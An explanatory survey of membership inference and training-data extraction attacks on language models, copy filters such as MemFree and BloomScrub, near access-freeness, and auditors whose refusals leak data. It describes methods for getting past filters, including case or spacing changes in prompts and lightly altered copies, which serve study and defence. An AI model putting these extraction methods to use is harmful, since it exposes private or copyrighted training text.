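Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, infer membership by repeated sampling. They give the model the first half of a text, collect 50 or 100 completions, and measure how much of the true second half each one reproduces in runs of consecutive words. They then combine these measurements into one score, for instance by taking the highest. The attack performed better with more completions.

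Both groups report the AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table compares their attacks with several that use the model's probabilities. Pythia and LLaMA are families of models with public weights, so the researchers could run both kinds of attack on them. WikiMIA is a collection of older and newer Wikipedia articles, and the Pile is Pythia's public training dataset.

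| Study | Model and test | Text-only attack | Attacks using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters, WikiMIA | 0.64 | 0.50 to 0.66 |
| He and colleagues | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters, Pile average | 0.67 | 0.62 to 0.70 |
| Hallinan and colleagues | LLaMA, 65 billion parameters, WikiMIA | 0.65 | 0.68 to 0.74 |
| Hallinan and colleagues | LLaMA, 65 billion parameters, two versions of the same articles | 0.64 | 0.54 to 0.58 |

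Withholding probabilities therefore made little difference to the average success of known attacks, but it had a larger effect on the most confident guesses. On WikiMIA, He and colleagues' attack identified 4.9% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 8.8% for Min-K%.

The text-only attack does better than the others in the last row. This is consistent with the inequality, because the attacks in the last column use particular formulas, which may be far from the best use of the probabilities.

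Older text-only attacks did much worse. Some adapted the label-only attacks on classifiers, altering the opening of a text and checking whether the model's continuation changed. Their AUCs on Pythia were between 0.49 and 0.51. He and colleagues suggest this is because pre-training uses each text only once or a few times, so the model's answers are hardly more stable for members than for non-members.

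The new attacks also work on models whose weights are private. He and colleagues report AUCs of 0.67 for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and 0.61 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Hallinan and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.93 for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct on a test that compares famous books with books published after the model's training data ends.

The attack by He and colleagues was right 62% of the time on Pythia and WikiMIA, with members and non-members weighted equally. That gives an advantage of A = 0.24 and a leakage of log2(1.24), or about 0.31 bits. This calculation assumes that the attacker can't guess membership with better than even odds before querying the model, which is false on WikiMIA.

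### Members and non-members from different years

Developers of commercial models rarely say exactly which texts they used, so researchers often rely on dates to infer them. WikiMIA treats Wikipedia articles written before 2017 as members of the training set and articles written after 2023 as non-members. But a reader can often tell an old article from a new one by the events it mentions, without querying any model. An attack may therefore score well partly because it detects the age or topic of a text.

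The text of the articles itself changes the prior. If someone could correctly classify 62% of the articles just by reading them, the prior vulnerability would be 0.62, and an attack that was right 62% of the time would show no leakage from the model. The 0.31 bits above would come entirely from the choice of articles.

Hayes and colleagues criticize several attacks with reported AUCs of about 0.8, citing earlier work by Duan, Meeus, Das, Maini and others. They note that current attacks often barely beat random guessing when researchers draw members and non-members from the same source. Although He and colleagues acknowledge the problem, they argue that telling training texts from newer ones has practical uses. They also tested their attack on the Pile, where both groups come from the same dataset. The attack's AUC for the largest Pythia model ranged from 0.54 on general web pages to 0.87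 on computer code.

Hallinan and colleagues built a harder test by comparing old and recent versions of the same Wikipedia article's summary, which removes most differences in topic. Against GPT-4o, their attack's AUC fell from 0.83 on separate old and new articles to 0.55 on paired versions. Against the largest LLaMA model, their attack's AUC stayed at 0.64, while Min-K%'s AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.58.

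Two versions of one summary share many sentences, so a model that has memorized the old version will also predict much of the new one well. The size of the drop therefore doesn't isolate how much date and topic had inflated the earlier scores. Hallinan and colleagues interpret the low scores for GPT-4o as a sign of better privacy protection, but the difficulty of the test could also explain them.

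### How strong the attacks are now

Hayes and colleagues trained their own models on a random part of a large collection of web pages, so that members and non-members differed only by chance. They then attacked the models with LiRA, giving it each model's exact loss on a text and calibrating it with 128 stand-in models.

For models trained once on a standard amount of data for their size, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699. If the curve of true-positive against false-positive rates is concave, an attack's accuracy at even odds can't exceed its AUC. The highest AUC therefore implies at most 69.9% correct guesses, an advantage of at most 0.398, and at most about 0.48 bits of leakage. The lowest AUC implies at most about 0.13 bits. These limits apply to LiRA's results, and a better attack might find more leakage.

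Repeated training on the same texts increased the risk. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 140-million-parameter model for ten passes over its dataset, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last. In another test, they kept the total amount of training constant but used half as many texts, each twice, and the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Texts used late in training were more exposed than earlier ones, and long texts were often more exposed than short ones.

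These results are hard to extrapolate to commercial models. On a fixed dataset, larger models were more vulnerable. But when the dataset grew in proportion to the model, as is usual, vulnerability showed no steady trend, and the largest model, with about a billion parameters, had an AUC of only 0.553. Commercial models are much larger, and their training data may contain many copies of popular texts. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) consider it intractable to prove rigorously whether a single text was in a large model's training data. In *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, they instead identify sets of likely members with a limited share of errors.

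Fine-tuned models are easier to attack. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, often private collection of texts, usually in several passes. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, compare the fine-tuned model's loss on each token with that of the original model. Averaging these differences over a whole text works poorly, because specialist terms that recur throughout the collection produce large differences for members and non-members alike. Chen and colleagues instead compare the two models over many short runs of tokens and count how many suggest membership, so a few extreme tokens can't dominate the result.

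Across eleven datasets, this attack had an average AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best of thirteen earlier attacks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it identified 14.6% of members, up from 5.2%.

An interface that returns only text blocks this attack, which needs the loss on every token, but other attacks remain. Hallinan et al. tested a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model that its developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Their text-only attack had an AUC of 0.85 on the fine-tuning data, compared with 0.92 for the best attack that used probabilities. On a small LLaMA model fine-tuned on medical conversations, a text-only attack by He et al. did as well as the perplexity attack, which uses probabilities. The text-only attack was right 79% of the time, which corresponds to a leakage of about 0.66 bits.

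## Blocking word-for-word copies

A model can reproduce its training data even when its confidence scores are hidden. Developers who worry about this often block any answer that repeats a long enough stretch of training data word for word. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built and tested such a filter in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. The filter stopped almost all exact copying, but the models often produced slightly altered copies instead.

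### Memorization-free decoding

The method, called memorization-free decoding or MemFree, works with n-grams, or runs of n consecutive tokens. Ippolito and colleagues used runs of ten. Before deployment, the developer stores the training data's 10-grams in a Bloom filter, a long row of bits in which each stored item switches on a few positions. A lookup reports a match if all of an item's positions are on. The filter never misses a stored item, but it sometimes reports a match for an item it does not hold (a false positive) because other items have switched on the same positions.

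MemFree checks each token before adding it to the answer. It joins the token the model has chosen to the nine tokens before it and looks up the resulting 10-gram. If there is a match, MemFree sets that token's probability to zero and the model chooses again, until it chooses a token that produces no match.

A Bloom filter needs −ln(f)/(ln 2)² bits per item for a false-positive rate of f, or about 9.6 bits when f is 1%. Storing every 10-gram in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte dataset, would take 40.5 gigabytes. Ippolito and colleagues reduced this to 1.6 gigabytes by storing only repeated 10-grams, since models are most likely to memorize text that appears many times.

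MemFree is a data-dependent filter, so the data-processing inequality gives no guarantee about it, and its decisions can themselves reveal training text.

### What the models wrote instead

Ippolito and colleagues tested MemFree on GPT-Neo, a family of models trained on the Pile. They ran the usual 50-token extraction test on 30,000 passages from the Pile, including many chosen because they appear there often. The 6-billion-parameter model reproduced more than 12,000 passages exactly without the filter and four with it. Those four appeared fewer than ten times in the Pile, so they were not in the Bloom filter.

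Similarity to the original, measured by BLEU, fell much less. BLEU ranges from 0 to 1 and reflects how many sequences of one to four words two texts share. With MemFree, the average BLEU score stayed near 0.6 for models of every size. Ippolito and colleagues count a score above 0.75 as a near-copy, but they also found memorized text in some answers that scored lower.

The models got past the filter by slightly altering the passages. One wrote "Wildife" for "Wildlife" and then continued with the department's name. Another changed "claim" to "claims", and others changed a capital letter or used a synonym. In one case the filter blocked the colon in an email link, so the model wrote "://" instead and then printed the email address. Most answers needed fewer than five changes in 50 tokens.

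A user can also ask for an altered copy. Ippolito and colleagues prompted two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with the first 100 words of well-known texts, which they left unchanged, wrote with doubled spaces, or put entirely in lower case or capitals. The table shows how many prompts produced a near-copy of the text that followed those words in the original.

| Texts | Model | Unchanged | Doubled spaces | Lower case | Capitals |
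|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 software licenses | Original GPT-3 | 23 | 8 | 14 | 1 |
| 42 software licenses | Later version | 30 | 25 | 25 | 13 |
| 100 famous speeches | Original GPT-3 | 20 | 1 | 14 | 0 |
| 100 famous speeches | Later version | 12 | 6 | 11 | 3 |

The models usually continued in the style of the prompt. A filter that stores only the original tokens would miss many of these copies, because changing the case or spacing of text changes its tokens.

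Exact matching also understates how much a model has memorized when no filter is present. In the GPT-Neo tests, including near-copies raised the number of memorized passages by up to a factor of two. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) likewise finds substantially more memorization when it counts near-copies. Its method searches the model's likely continuations for near-copies, which gives a guaranteed lower limit on the probability of producing one and takes far less computation than repeated sampling.

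### How much an altered copy gives away

Suppose a model has memorized a 50-word passage. Given the right prompt, it prints the passage 80% of the time and otherwise gives an unrelated reply. If an output-only filter replaces one randomly chosen word in every copy, the share of answers containing the exact passage falls from 80% to zero.

How much the filter hinders an attacker depends on what the attacker knows and wants. If the attacker knows that the passage is one of 1,000 equally likely and very different paragraphs, one wrong word makes no difference. With or without the filter, the attacker has an 80.02% chance of naming the right paragraph, and the leakage is 9.6 bits.

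An attacker without such a list has to work out the wording. Suppose the attacker initially thinks each of the 50 positions could hold any of 20 words, with every combination equally likely. After seeing an altered copy, the attacker does not know which of the 50 words is wrong or which of the 19 alternatives belongs there, so 950 passages remain possible. The chance of getting every word right falls from 80% to 0.08%, and the min-entropy leakage falls from about 216 bits to 206.

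Few attackers need every word. A gain function that credits near-matches describes the more usual goal:

g(w,x) = 1 if the guess w differs from the passage x in at most two words, and 0 otherwise

This attacker can submit the displayed text, which succeeds 80% of the time with or without the filter, so the g-leakage does not change.

| What counts as success | Without the filter | With the filter |
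|---|---|---|
| The answer contains the exact passage | 80% | 0% |
| The attacker picks the passage from a list of 1,000 | 80.02% | 80.02% |
| The attacker has no list and gets every word right | 80% | 0.08% |
| The attacker has no list and gets at most two words wrong | 80% | 80% |

Many of MemFree's changes are easier to undo than a random replacement. Anyone who reads "Wildife" can correct it to "Wildlife", so even an attacker who wants the exact wording can recover it.

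The definition of a near-match can also be too broad. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) criticizes a study that counted any five matching words as evidence that a model had memorized part of a book. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" could match by coincidence. Researchers normally require at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper also warns against prompts that contain the text they are meant to extract. An attacker who can write such a prompt already knows the text, so the answer leaks little or nothing.

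Measuring exact copying can also overstate how much private information a model reveals. *Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy* describes models fine-tuned on invented biographies containing personal details. The models that were better at memorizing the biographies word for word did not necessarily reveal more of those details in chat.

### Rewriting long quotations

*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes BloomScrub, a system that checks an answer after the model has finished writing it. BloomScrub stores every 25-character string from a protected collection in a Bloom filter, ignoring differences in case, spacing and punctuation. It joins overlapping matches in the answer into longer quotations. If any quotation exceeds a set limit, such as 50 characters, a second model rewrites the answer with instructions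 to change the quoted parts. The system repeats this several times if necessary, and can decline to answer if a long quotation remains.

Because a Bloom filter never misses a stored string, the system can guarantee the limit by declining to answer when a rewritten answer still exceeds it. On a collection of New York Times articles, 10.9% of the rewritten answers still contained a quotation longer than 50 characters. Some of these quotations were long names, such as "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints" (62 characters). When the system declined in those cases, no quotations over the limit remained, and relevance fell slightly, from 2.9 to 2.6 on a five-point scale.

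BloomScrub catches copies that differ only in case, spacing or punctuation, and its rewriting moved answers further from the originals than MemFree did. But its guarantee covers only literal quotations. Zhang and colleagues call a guarantee against paraphrased copying an open problem. The limit also applies to each answer separately, so a user can still collect short quotations over many answers.

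### Mixing two models' predictions

Another approach makes memorized text less likely in the first place. Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, train two models on collections that have no protected works in common. Their method, CP-Fuse, combines the two models' probabilities for each next token:

log p(token) = α log p₁(token) + β log p₂(token) + γ

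The constant γ makes the probabilities add up to 1. CP-Fuse recalculates the weights α and β at every step, giving less weight to the model that has assigned the higher probability to the text so far. If the answer begins to follow a passage that only the first model has memorized, the second model gets more weight and moves the answer away from that passage.

Abad and colleagues tested this on models they had deliberately overtrained, each with 50 passes over 3,000 examples. The table gives averages for the worst 5% of answers on one model's training examples. The plagiarism score comes from JPlag, which detects copied code.

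| Method | Python: exact match, characters | Python: plagiarism score | Stories: exact match, characters | Stories: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1,470 | 1.00 | 1,316 | 1.00 |
| MemFree | 165 | 0.99 | 64 | 0.20 |
| CP-Fuse | 70 | 0.03 | 28 | 0.02 |
| Model that never saw the examples | 43 | 0.01 | 26 | 0.02 |

MemFree reduced near-copying considerably in stories. In code, it cut exact matches by almost 90% but barely changed the plagiarism score. One likely reason is that changing the spacing or a variable name doesn't change what a program does, whereas changing a word can change the rest of a story.

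MemFree also damaged some code. On one set of programming problems, the model's first-attempt success rate fell from 43% to 32%, partly because a forced change to a variable name broke the program. With CP-Fuse, the rate was 47%.

CP-Fuse relies on the protected works being split between the two models' training sets with no overlap. A famous passage that appears in both sets gets no protection, because both models may have memorized it.

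*A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) proposes a simpler mixture called TokenSwap. For a chosen set of tokens, such as common function words, it replaces the main model's probabilities with those of an auxiliary model, rescaled to keep the same total. This can interrupt a memorized sentence at an "of" or a "the". TokenSwap doesn't limit the length of a copy, because it doesn't affect a passage that contains none of the chosen tokens.

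### Near access-freeness

CP-Fuse builds on a definition from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023), by Vyas, Kakade and Barak. For each protected work c, they imagine a safe model that had no access to c during training. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every work c, prompt x and answer y,

log₂ [ p(y | x) / safe_c(y | x) ] ≤ k

The model p is therefore at most 2^k times as likely as the safe model to produce any given kind of answer, including anything substantially similar to c, so the definition also covers near-copies. If the safe model would reproduce a passage by chance once in 10^30 attempts and k is 20, p does so at most about once in 10^24.

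One way to build such a model is to divide the training data in two so that each work is in only one half, then train models q₁ and q₂ on the halves. The combined model gives each answer the smaller of its two probabilities, divided by a constant Z that makes the total 1:

p(y | x) = min[ q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x) ] / Z

One of the two models never saw c, and p is at most 1/Z times as likely as that model to give any particular answer. The guarantee for this prompt is therefore k = log₂(1/Z). If Z is 1/2, k is one bit.

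Cohen (2025) shows in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that this construction can still copy a work exactly. Suppose q₁ always prints a whole book when given a short description of it, while q₂ does so with probability 2^−300. Every other answer has probability zero under q₁, so the smaller of the two probabilities is positive only for the book, and dividing by Z gives the book a probability of 1. The theorem still holds, but k is 300, so the guarantee rules nothing out for this prompt. The user needs to know only the book's ideas, which copyright does not protect.

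Even a small k that holds for every prompt does not prevent copying over many queries. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip, while the actual model answers prompt i with the i-th bit of the training data 53.6% of the time. This model satisfies the definition with k = 0.1, but a user who repeats a prompt 1,000 times and takes the majority answer gets that bit right about 99% of the time. Cohen proves that, for any positive k, some near access-free models let a user reconstruct the entire training set. The same accumulation over queries limits output filters.

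The definition also faces legal and practical objections. Cohen cites an argument by Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann that someone who copied a work can't defend themselves by saying they would otherwise have copied it from another source. Elkin-Koren and colleagues object that the definition is too strict about facts and fair use but too lenient when many documents quote the same work. The safe model must also be trained without any copies or adaptations of the work, and removing them all from a large model's training data is probably infeasible.

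*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of the sorting by using a safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, the method stays as close as possible to a stronger, riskier model while keeping within a set allowance of relative entropy from the safe one. Any unused allowance carries over to later tokens, and the allowances add up to a budget K for the whole answer.

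This guarantee limits an average, which is weaker than limiting every possible answer. Printing one particular passage with certainty uses up −ln(P) of the budget, where P is the safe model's probability of producing it. If the safe model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 1/50, the passage uses about 196. Allowing 1 per token over a 200-token answer gives a budget of 200, which would in principle permit an exact copy of the passage. The method makes this harder by releasing the budget gradually, since copying usually starts early in an answer. He, Hayase and colleagues also tested a version that limits the worst case.

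He, Hayase and colleagues compared their method with TokenSwap and MemFree at settings that removed at least 75% of the difference in copying between the two models, using measures of both exact and near-copying. With Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model, 53% of the factual claims in biographies written with their method were correct, compared with 44% for TokenSwap and 37% for MemFree. MemFree reached the 75% threshold for only one of six pairs of models. The researchers caution that their guarantee does not certify that an answer is non-infringing.

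Cohen proposes protecting users instead. If a user would be very unlikely to copy a work using a model trained without it, their chance of copying it with the actual model must also stay below a chosen limit, however many prompts they send. Cohen proves that differentially private training can provide this guarantee if no protected work contributes to more than one item in the training data. The main difficulty is that nobody can check how likely a particular user would be to copy a work using a model trained without it.

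| Approach | What it guarantees | Who benefits | Does the guarantee cover near-copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemFree | No stored run of ten tokens in an answer | Owners of the stored text | No |
| BloomScrub, if it may decline | No stored quotation above a set length in an answer | Owners of the stored text | Only changes in case, spacing and punctuation |
| CP-Fuse and TokenSwap | No fixed limit on copying | Owners of works that only one model has memorized | No, though tests show fewer |
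| Near access-freeness | For one prompt, copying at most 2^k times as likely as from a safe model | Owners of works the safe model never saw | Yes |
| Anchored Decoding | Limited average divergence from a safe model in one answer | Owners of works absent from the licensed data | Yes, but weakly if the budget is large |
| Cohen's clean-room definition | A limited chance of copying over a whole session | Users who would rarely copy without access to the work | Yes |

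### The case for copy filters

Copy filters require little extra computation. MemFree can check 10,000 n-grams in about 50 milliseconds on one processor core, and He, Hayase and colleagues measured no slowdown when they added it to a 70-billion-parameter model. Anchored Decoding made the same model about 1.1 times slower and requires a second model. BloomScrub requires extra rewriting, but it works with any model that returns text.

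Filters that block exact copies also suit ordinary users, who have no reason to type in capitals or piece together an answer from fragments. These users may not recognize a long copied passage, and a filter can keep them from receiving one. MemFree made little difference to answers that were already unlike the training text. Ippolito and colleagues consider defenses against exact copying necessary but not sufficient.

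For copyright, the text a system displays may matter more than what an attacker could infer from it. A plaintiff in the United States must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Long verbatim quotations also weaken a defense of fair use. Copyright does not protect facts, so a developer may want a filter that changes the wording and keeps the information. BloomScrub's rewriting can do this even if it leaks every fact in an article. MemFree's near-copies are harder to defend, since a misspelled word or a new variable name may leave the text substantially similar.

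Protecting privacy requires removing the information itself, because that is usually what causes the harm. A phone number is much shorter than BloomScrub's 50-character limit, and a rewrite that preserves the facts will preserve the number too.

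## Refused queries in statistical databases

A filter that consults secret data can reveal some of that data by refusing to answer. This can happen in statistical databases, which hold records about individuals but answer only aggregate questions, such as the total or the maximum of a group's salaries. Because a user can sometimes combine several answers to work out one person's value, many designs include an auditor, a program that checks each new query against the earlier ones and denies it if the answer would expose someone. *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) showed that these denials can leak information and proposed a kind of auditor whose denials do not. The journal version, *Denials leak information*, appeared in 2013.

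### How a denial gives a value away

Suppose a database holds three people's numbers, a, b and c. A user asks for the largest and learns that it is 9. The user then asks for the larger of a and b. If the answer is 9, the auditor can release it, because c could still be anything up to 9. If the answer is 7, releasing it would show that c is 9, because one of the three must be 9.

An auditor that looks at the true answer therefore denies the query only when the answer is below 9. Denying the query hides the answer, 7, but a user who knows this rule can conclude from the denial that c is 9, which is the value the auditor was trying to protect.

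Suppose each number is a whole number from 1 to 10, with all combinations equally likely at first. Of the 217 combinations whose maximum is 9, 81 have c equal to 9, so after the first answer the user puts the probability that c is 9 at 37%. The auditor denies the second query in 64 of the 217, which makes the user certain that c is 9. In the other 153, the probability falls to 11%. Min-entropy leakage about c from the second query is zero, because 9 remains a best guess either way, but the problem does show up under a run-conditioned measure or a gain function that rewards certainty.

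The user can repeat the attack on other people. In a database of 900 people with no tied values, the user could form 300 separate groups of three and send the same two queries about each. If the values are in random order, the third person has the largest value in about 100 groups, and the denials reveal those values exactly. Kenthapadi reports in *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy* that an attacker could use some previously suggested auditors to compromise a large fraction of the individuals in the data.

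Those designs had borrowed a test from a different problem, offline auditing, in which an investigator has a finished list of queries and true answers and wants to know whether they already expose anyone. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* gives the test for maximum queries, which comes from earlier work by Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan. For each person, the investigator finds the lowest maximum among all the queries that include them, which is the tightest upper limit on their value. A query exposes someone if its maximum is the tightest limit for exactly one of its members, because everyone else in the query must then have a lower value. In the example, an answer of 7 lowers the limit for a and b, leaving c as the only person who could have the 9.

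The test is correct for a finished list. But it is a mistake to run it on the true answer to a new query and let the user see whether it passed, because the result can reveal information about that answer.

Shmatikov's slides include two more examples, credited to Nissim. In the first, a user learns that three numbers add up to 15 and then asks for the largest. The only answer that would expose anyone is 5, since all three numbers must then be 5. If the query is denied, the user can therefore infer the whole database.

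In the second, all values lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor tries to prevent a user from locating any value to within one unit. It denies a query for the sum of the first two values. The user infers that both are between 0 and 1, or both between 99 and 100, because only sums that extreme would locate a value so precisely. The user then asks for the sum of the second and third values, and the auditor answers 50. The second value can't be 99 or more, so the first two values are between 0 and 1, and the third is between 49 and 50. The only answer released was harmless by itself, but the auditor did not account for what its earlier denial had revealed.

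The data-processing inequality holds in all of these cases. The auditor's decisions depend only on the queries and the true answers, so the auditor is an output-only filter if we treat the true answers as the raw output. On average, it therefore leaks no more than a database that answers every query. That guarantee is of little use here, because the auditor is meant to prevent disclosures that such a database would allow.

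### Denials the user could have predicted

Kenthapadi and colleagues remedy this by making the decision depend only on information the user already has. An auditor is simulatable if a second program, the simulator, can reproduce its decisions from the past queries, the past answers and the new query, without access to the database. If the auditor makes random choices, the simulator must deny each query with the same probability as the auditor.

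Let h stand for the past queries and responses together with the new query, and let x be the contents of the database. For a simulatable auditor,

P(denial | x, h) = P(denial | h)

Bayes' theorem then gives the user's belief after a denial:

P(x | h, denial) = P(x | h) × P(denial | x, h) / P(denial | h) = P(x | h)

The denial does not change the user's belief, whatever the user's prior or goal, because the user could have run the simulator before sending the query. This is the data-processing inequality with the past answers as the raw output and the denial as the processed version.

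Simulatability applies only to denials, so an auditor that answers every query satisfies it without protecting anyone. To protect people, the auditor also has to consider every answer consistent with the past ones and deny the query if any of them would expose someone.

This calculation is short for maximum queries because the test for exposure depends only on how the new answer ranks among the earlier ones. With k different earlier answers, the auditor needs to check only 2k + 1 cases, since the new answer can equal one of them, fall between two neighbors, or lie above or below them all. In the three-person example, the answer can't be above 9. An answer of 9 would be harmless, but a lower answer would expose c, so the auditor denies the query even if the true answer is 9.

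Sums of unrestricted real numbers are easier still to audit. If a user knows the sum of a, b and c and asks for the sum of a and b, the answer will reveal c by subtraction, whatever the values are. Whether a set of sums exposes someone therefore depends only on which people each query covers, and an auditor that checks only this coverage is already simulatable.

### The cost in refused queries

Simulatable auditors deny many queries that they could have answered safely. In the whole-number example, the simulatable auditor always denies the second query, although the answer would be harmless 71% of the time. The leaky auditor denies it only in the other 29% of cases.

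With some data, the strict rule would block every query. Suppose a database records yes or no for each person, and a user asks how many of 100 people said yes. The answer might be 100, which would reveal everyone's response, so an auditor that considers every possible answer has to deny this query and the same query about any other group. Shmatikov notes that this seems to be a reason for the auditor to look at the actual data, which is how denials begin to leak information.

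Exact disclosure is also too narrow a standard of harm. Someone who learns that a salary is between $49,990 and $50,010 knows nearly everything of interest about it. Kenthapadi and colleagues therefore added a probabilistic definition, under which a value is compromised if the probability that it lies in a small interval changes substantially after the user sees the answers. In the example of values between 0 and 100, if every value is equally likely at first, the probability that the first person's value is between 0 and 1 rises from 1% to 100%, which is clearly a breach.

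A probabilistic standard also lets an auditor disregard very unlikely breaches. If 100 people each say yes or no independently with equal probability, the chance that they all agree is below 1 in 10^29. The auditor can draw many random databases that fit the past answers, work out what the new answer would reveal in each, and deny the query only if too many of them lead to a breach. The auditor never uses the true data to decide, so its denials still reveal nothing. However, there is a small chance that a released answer exposes somebody.

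Kenthapadi and colleagues showed how to audit maximum queries under the exact definition and sums under the probabilistic one. Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006), in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing*, extended the method to mixtures of maximum and minimum queries under both definitions. They also found that a sum auditor can answer most queries on large databases.

A denial can reveal information without violating privacy, as long as that information is harmless. In the example with a sum of 15, an auditor could deny the query for the largest number whenever the true answer is 6 or less, and answer it otherwise. A denial would then tell the user that all three numbers are between 3 and 6, but not the exact value of any of them. A simulatable auditor would have to deny the query in every case, because 5 is a possible answer. The more permissive auditor has to keep track of what each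 denial revealed, since a later answer could narrow the range further.

Lu, Vaidya and colleagues (2014) propose this kind of bookkeeping in *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*. Their auditor works out everything each denial reveals and takes it into account when judging later queries. The method handles mixtures of sums, maximums, minimums and deviations, but each decision requires solving optimization problems. In the example with a maximum of 9, bookkeeping doesn't let the auditor answer any more queries. The auditor has to deny the query when the true answer is below 9, and it can make that denial ambiguous only by also denying some queries whose true answer is 9.

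### Monitors that track what the user believes

An auditor can also limit how confident the user may become. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies* (Mardziel, Magill and colleagues, 2011) presents a monitor that does this for queries about one person's data. *Modeling, Quantifying, and Limiting Adversary Knowledge* (Mardziel, 2015) describes the setting as a person who keeps their records on a home server and lets outside services query them. The monitor tracks each service's beliefs about the person's data as a probability distribution. The person chooses a threshold h, the highest probability that the service may assign to any one value.

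Mardziel's main example concerns a birthday, with the days of the year numbered from 0 to 364 and all equally likely. On day 100, a service asks whether the birthday falls within the seven days starting today. The answer is yes, which leaves days 100 to 106. On day 101, the service asks again. A second yes would leave six days, but a no would leave only day 100.

Suppose the person objects only to the service becoming certain of their birthday. A monitor that checks only the actual answer would respond to the second query if the birthday is on any of days 101 to 106 and refuse if it is on day 100, so the service could infer day 100 from a refusal. A monitor that checks the average would answer the second query, because the service's average chance of guessing the birthday afterward is 2/7, far below certainty. If the birthday is on day 100, that answer would reveal it.

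| What the monitor checks before the second query | If the birthday is day 100 | If the birthday is one of days 101 to 106 |
|---|---|---|
| The actual answer | Refuses, which reveals the day | Answers yes, leaving six days |
| The average over possible answers | Answers no, which reveals the day | Answers yes, leaving six days |
| Every possible answer | Refuses, leaving seven days | Refuses, leaving seven days |

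The monitor that Mardziel and colleagues designed uses the last rule. Before answering a query, it calculates the worst case over all answers that the service considers possible:

worst case = max over answers y of [ max over x of P(x | past answers, y) ]

The monitor answers a query only if every possible answer would keep the service's belief within the threshold h. Mardziel proves that a belief that starts within the threshold then stays within it. Any answer the monitor gives has already passed this check. A refusal doesn't change the belief, because it depends only on the query and the past answers, which the service already knows.

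The rule still allows some further questions. If the service waits until day 102 to ask again, a yes would leave five possible days and a no would leave two, so the monitor answers.

The monitor takes into account the actual past answers, so it can approve some queries that a check made in advance would reject. Suppose the threshold is 1/4 and a service plans to ask its question on days 200 and 205. Two yes answers would leave only days 205 and 206, so a check of the whole plan fails. But if the first answer is no, the second will leave at least five days, so the monitor can allow the second query.

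If a service asks on days 100 and 101 and always gets an answer, its average chance of guessing a person's birthday is only about 1.1%. Mardziel calculates that the chance is over 91 times higher for people born on day 100 or day 107, because their two answers differ and so identify the day.

This works only if the monitor correctly models what the service believes. If the service already knows that the birthday is in an even-numbered week and the monitor's model omits this, the monitor may approve an answer that takes the service over the threshold. Mardziel suggests that the monitor keep several possible starting beliefs and answer only if the service would stay within the threshold under all of them.

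The calculation also takes a lot of computation, and the usual approximate inference is risky because it can underestimate what an attacker knows, as Calderón Trilla, Hicks and colleagues point out in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation*. The monitor therefore uses approximations that may overstate the service's confidence but never understate it, so it refuses some queries unnecessarily. It groups possible values into geometric regions and keeps limits on the probability of each. A longer version of the work, *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies using Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (Mardziel, Magill and colleagues, 2013), found that simpler regions made the test queries much faster to check with little or no loss of precision.

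Two services can defeat separate monitoring by sharing answers. If one asks the birthday question on day 100 and the other asks it on day 101, each answer may pass the check on its own even though the two together reveal the birthday. The monitor could instead keep one shared belief for all services. But if some answers are random, an extra answer can lower confidence, so the shared belief may be less certain than that of a service that saw only its own answers. Mardziel's compromise is to track both the shared and individual beliefs and refuse a query if either fails the check.

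## GitHub Copilot's filter and the private-key experiment

A filter that checks a language model's answers against the training data can reveal training text that the model alone would not, because the filter has direct access to that text. It is therefore not bound by the limit that applies to a database auditor, which can leak information by refusing a query but on average leaks no more than a database that answers every query. Researchers demonstrated this kind of leak on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. They then used a simulated filter to recover private cryptographic keys that the underlying models had not been trained on.

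### Why the inequality fails

Suppose an attacker has a text t and thinks t is equally likely to have been in the training data or not. The attacker supplies t and asks the model to repeat it. Whether or not the model was trained on t, it repeats t with probability 0.9 and otherwise writes something else. The two rows of the channel are identical, so the attacker's chance of guessing correctly stays at 0.5 and the model leaks nothing.

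Now add a filter that blocks t only if t is in the training data.

| What the user sees | Probability if t was in the training data | Probability if it was not |
|---|---|---|
| The text t | 0 | 0.9 |
| A refusal | 0.9 | 0 |
| Something else | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The attacker guesses "out" after seeing t, "in" after a refusal, and at random after anything else. The guess is correct with probability 0.45 + 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.95, so the leakage rises from 0 to log2(0.95/0.5), or 0.926 bits.

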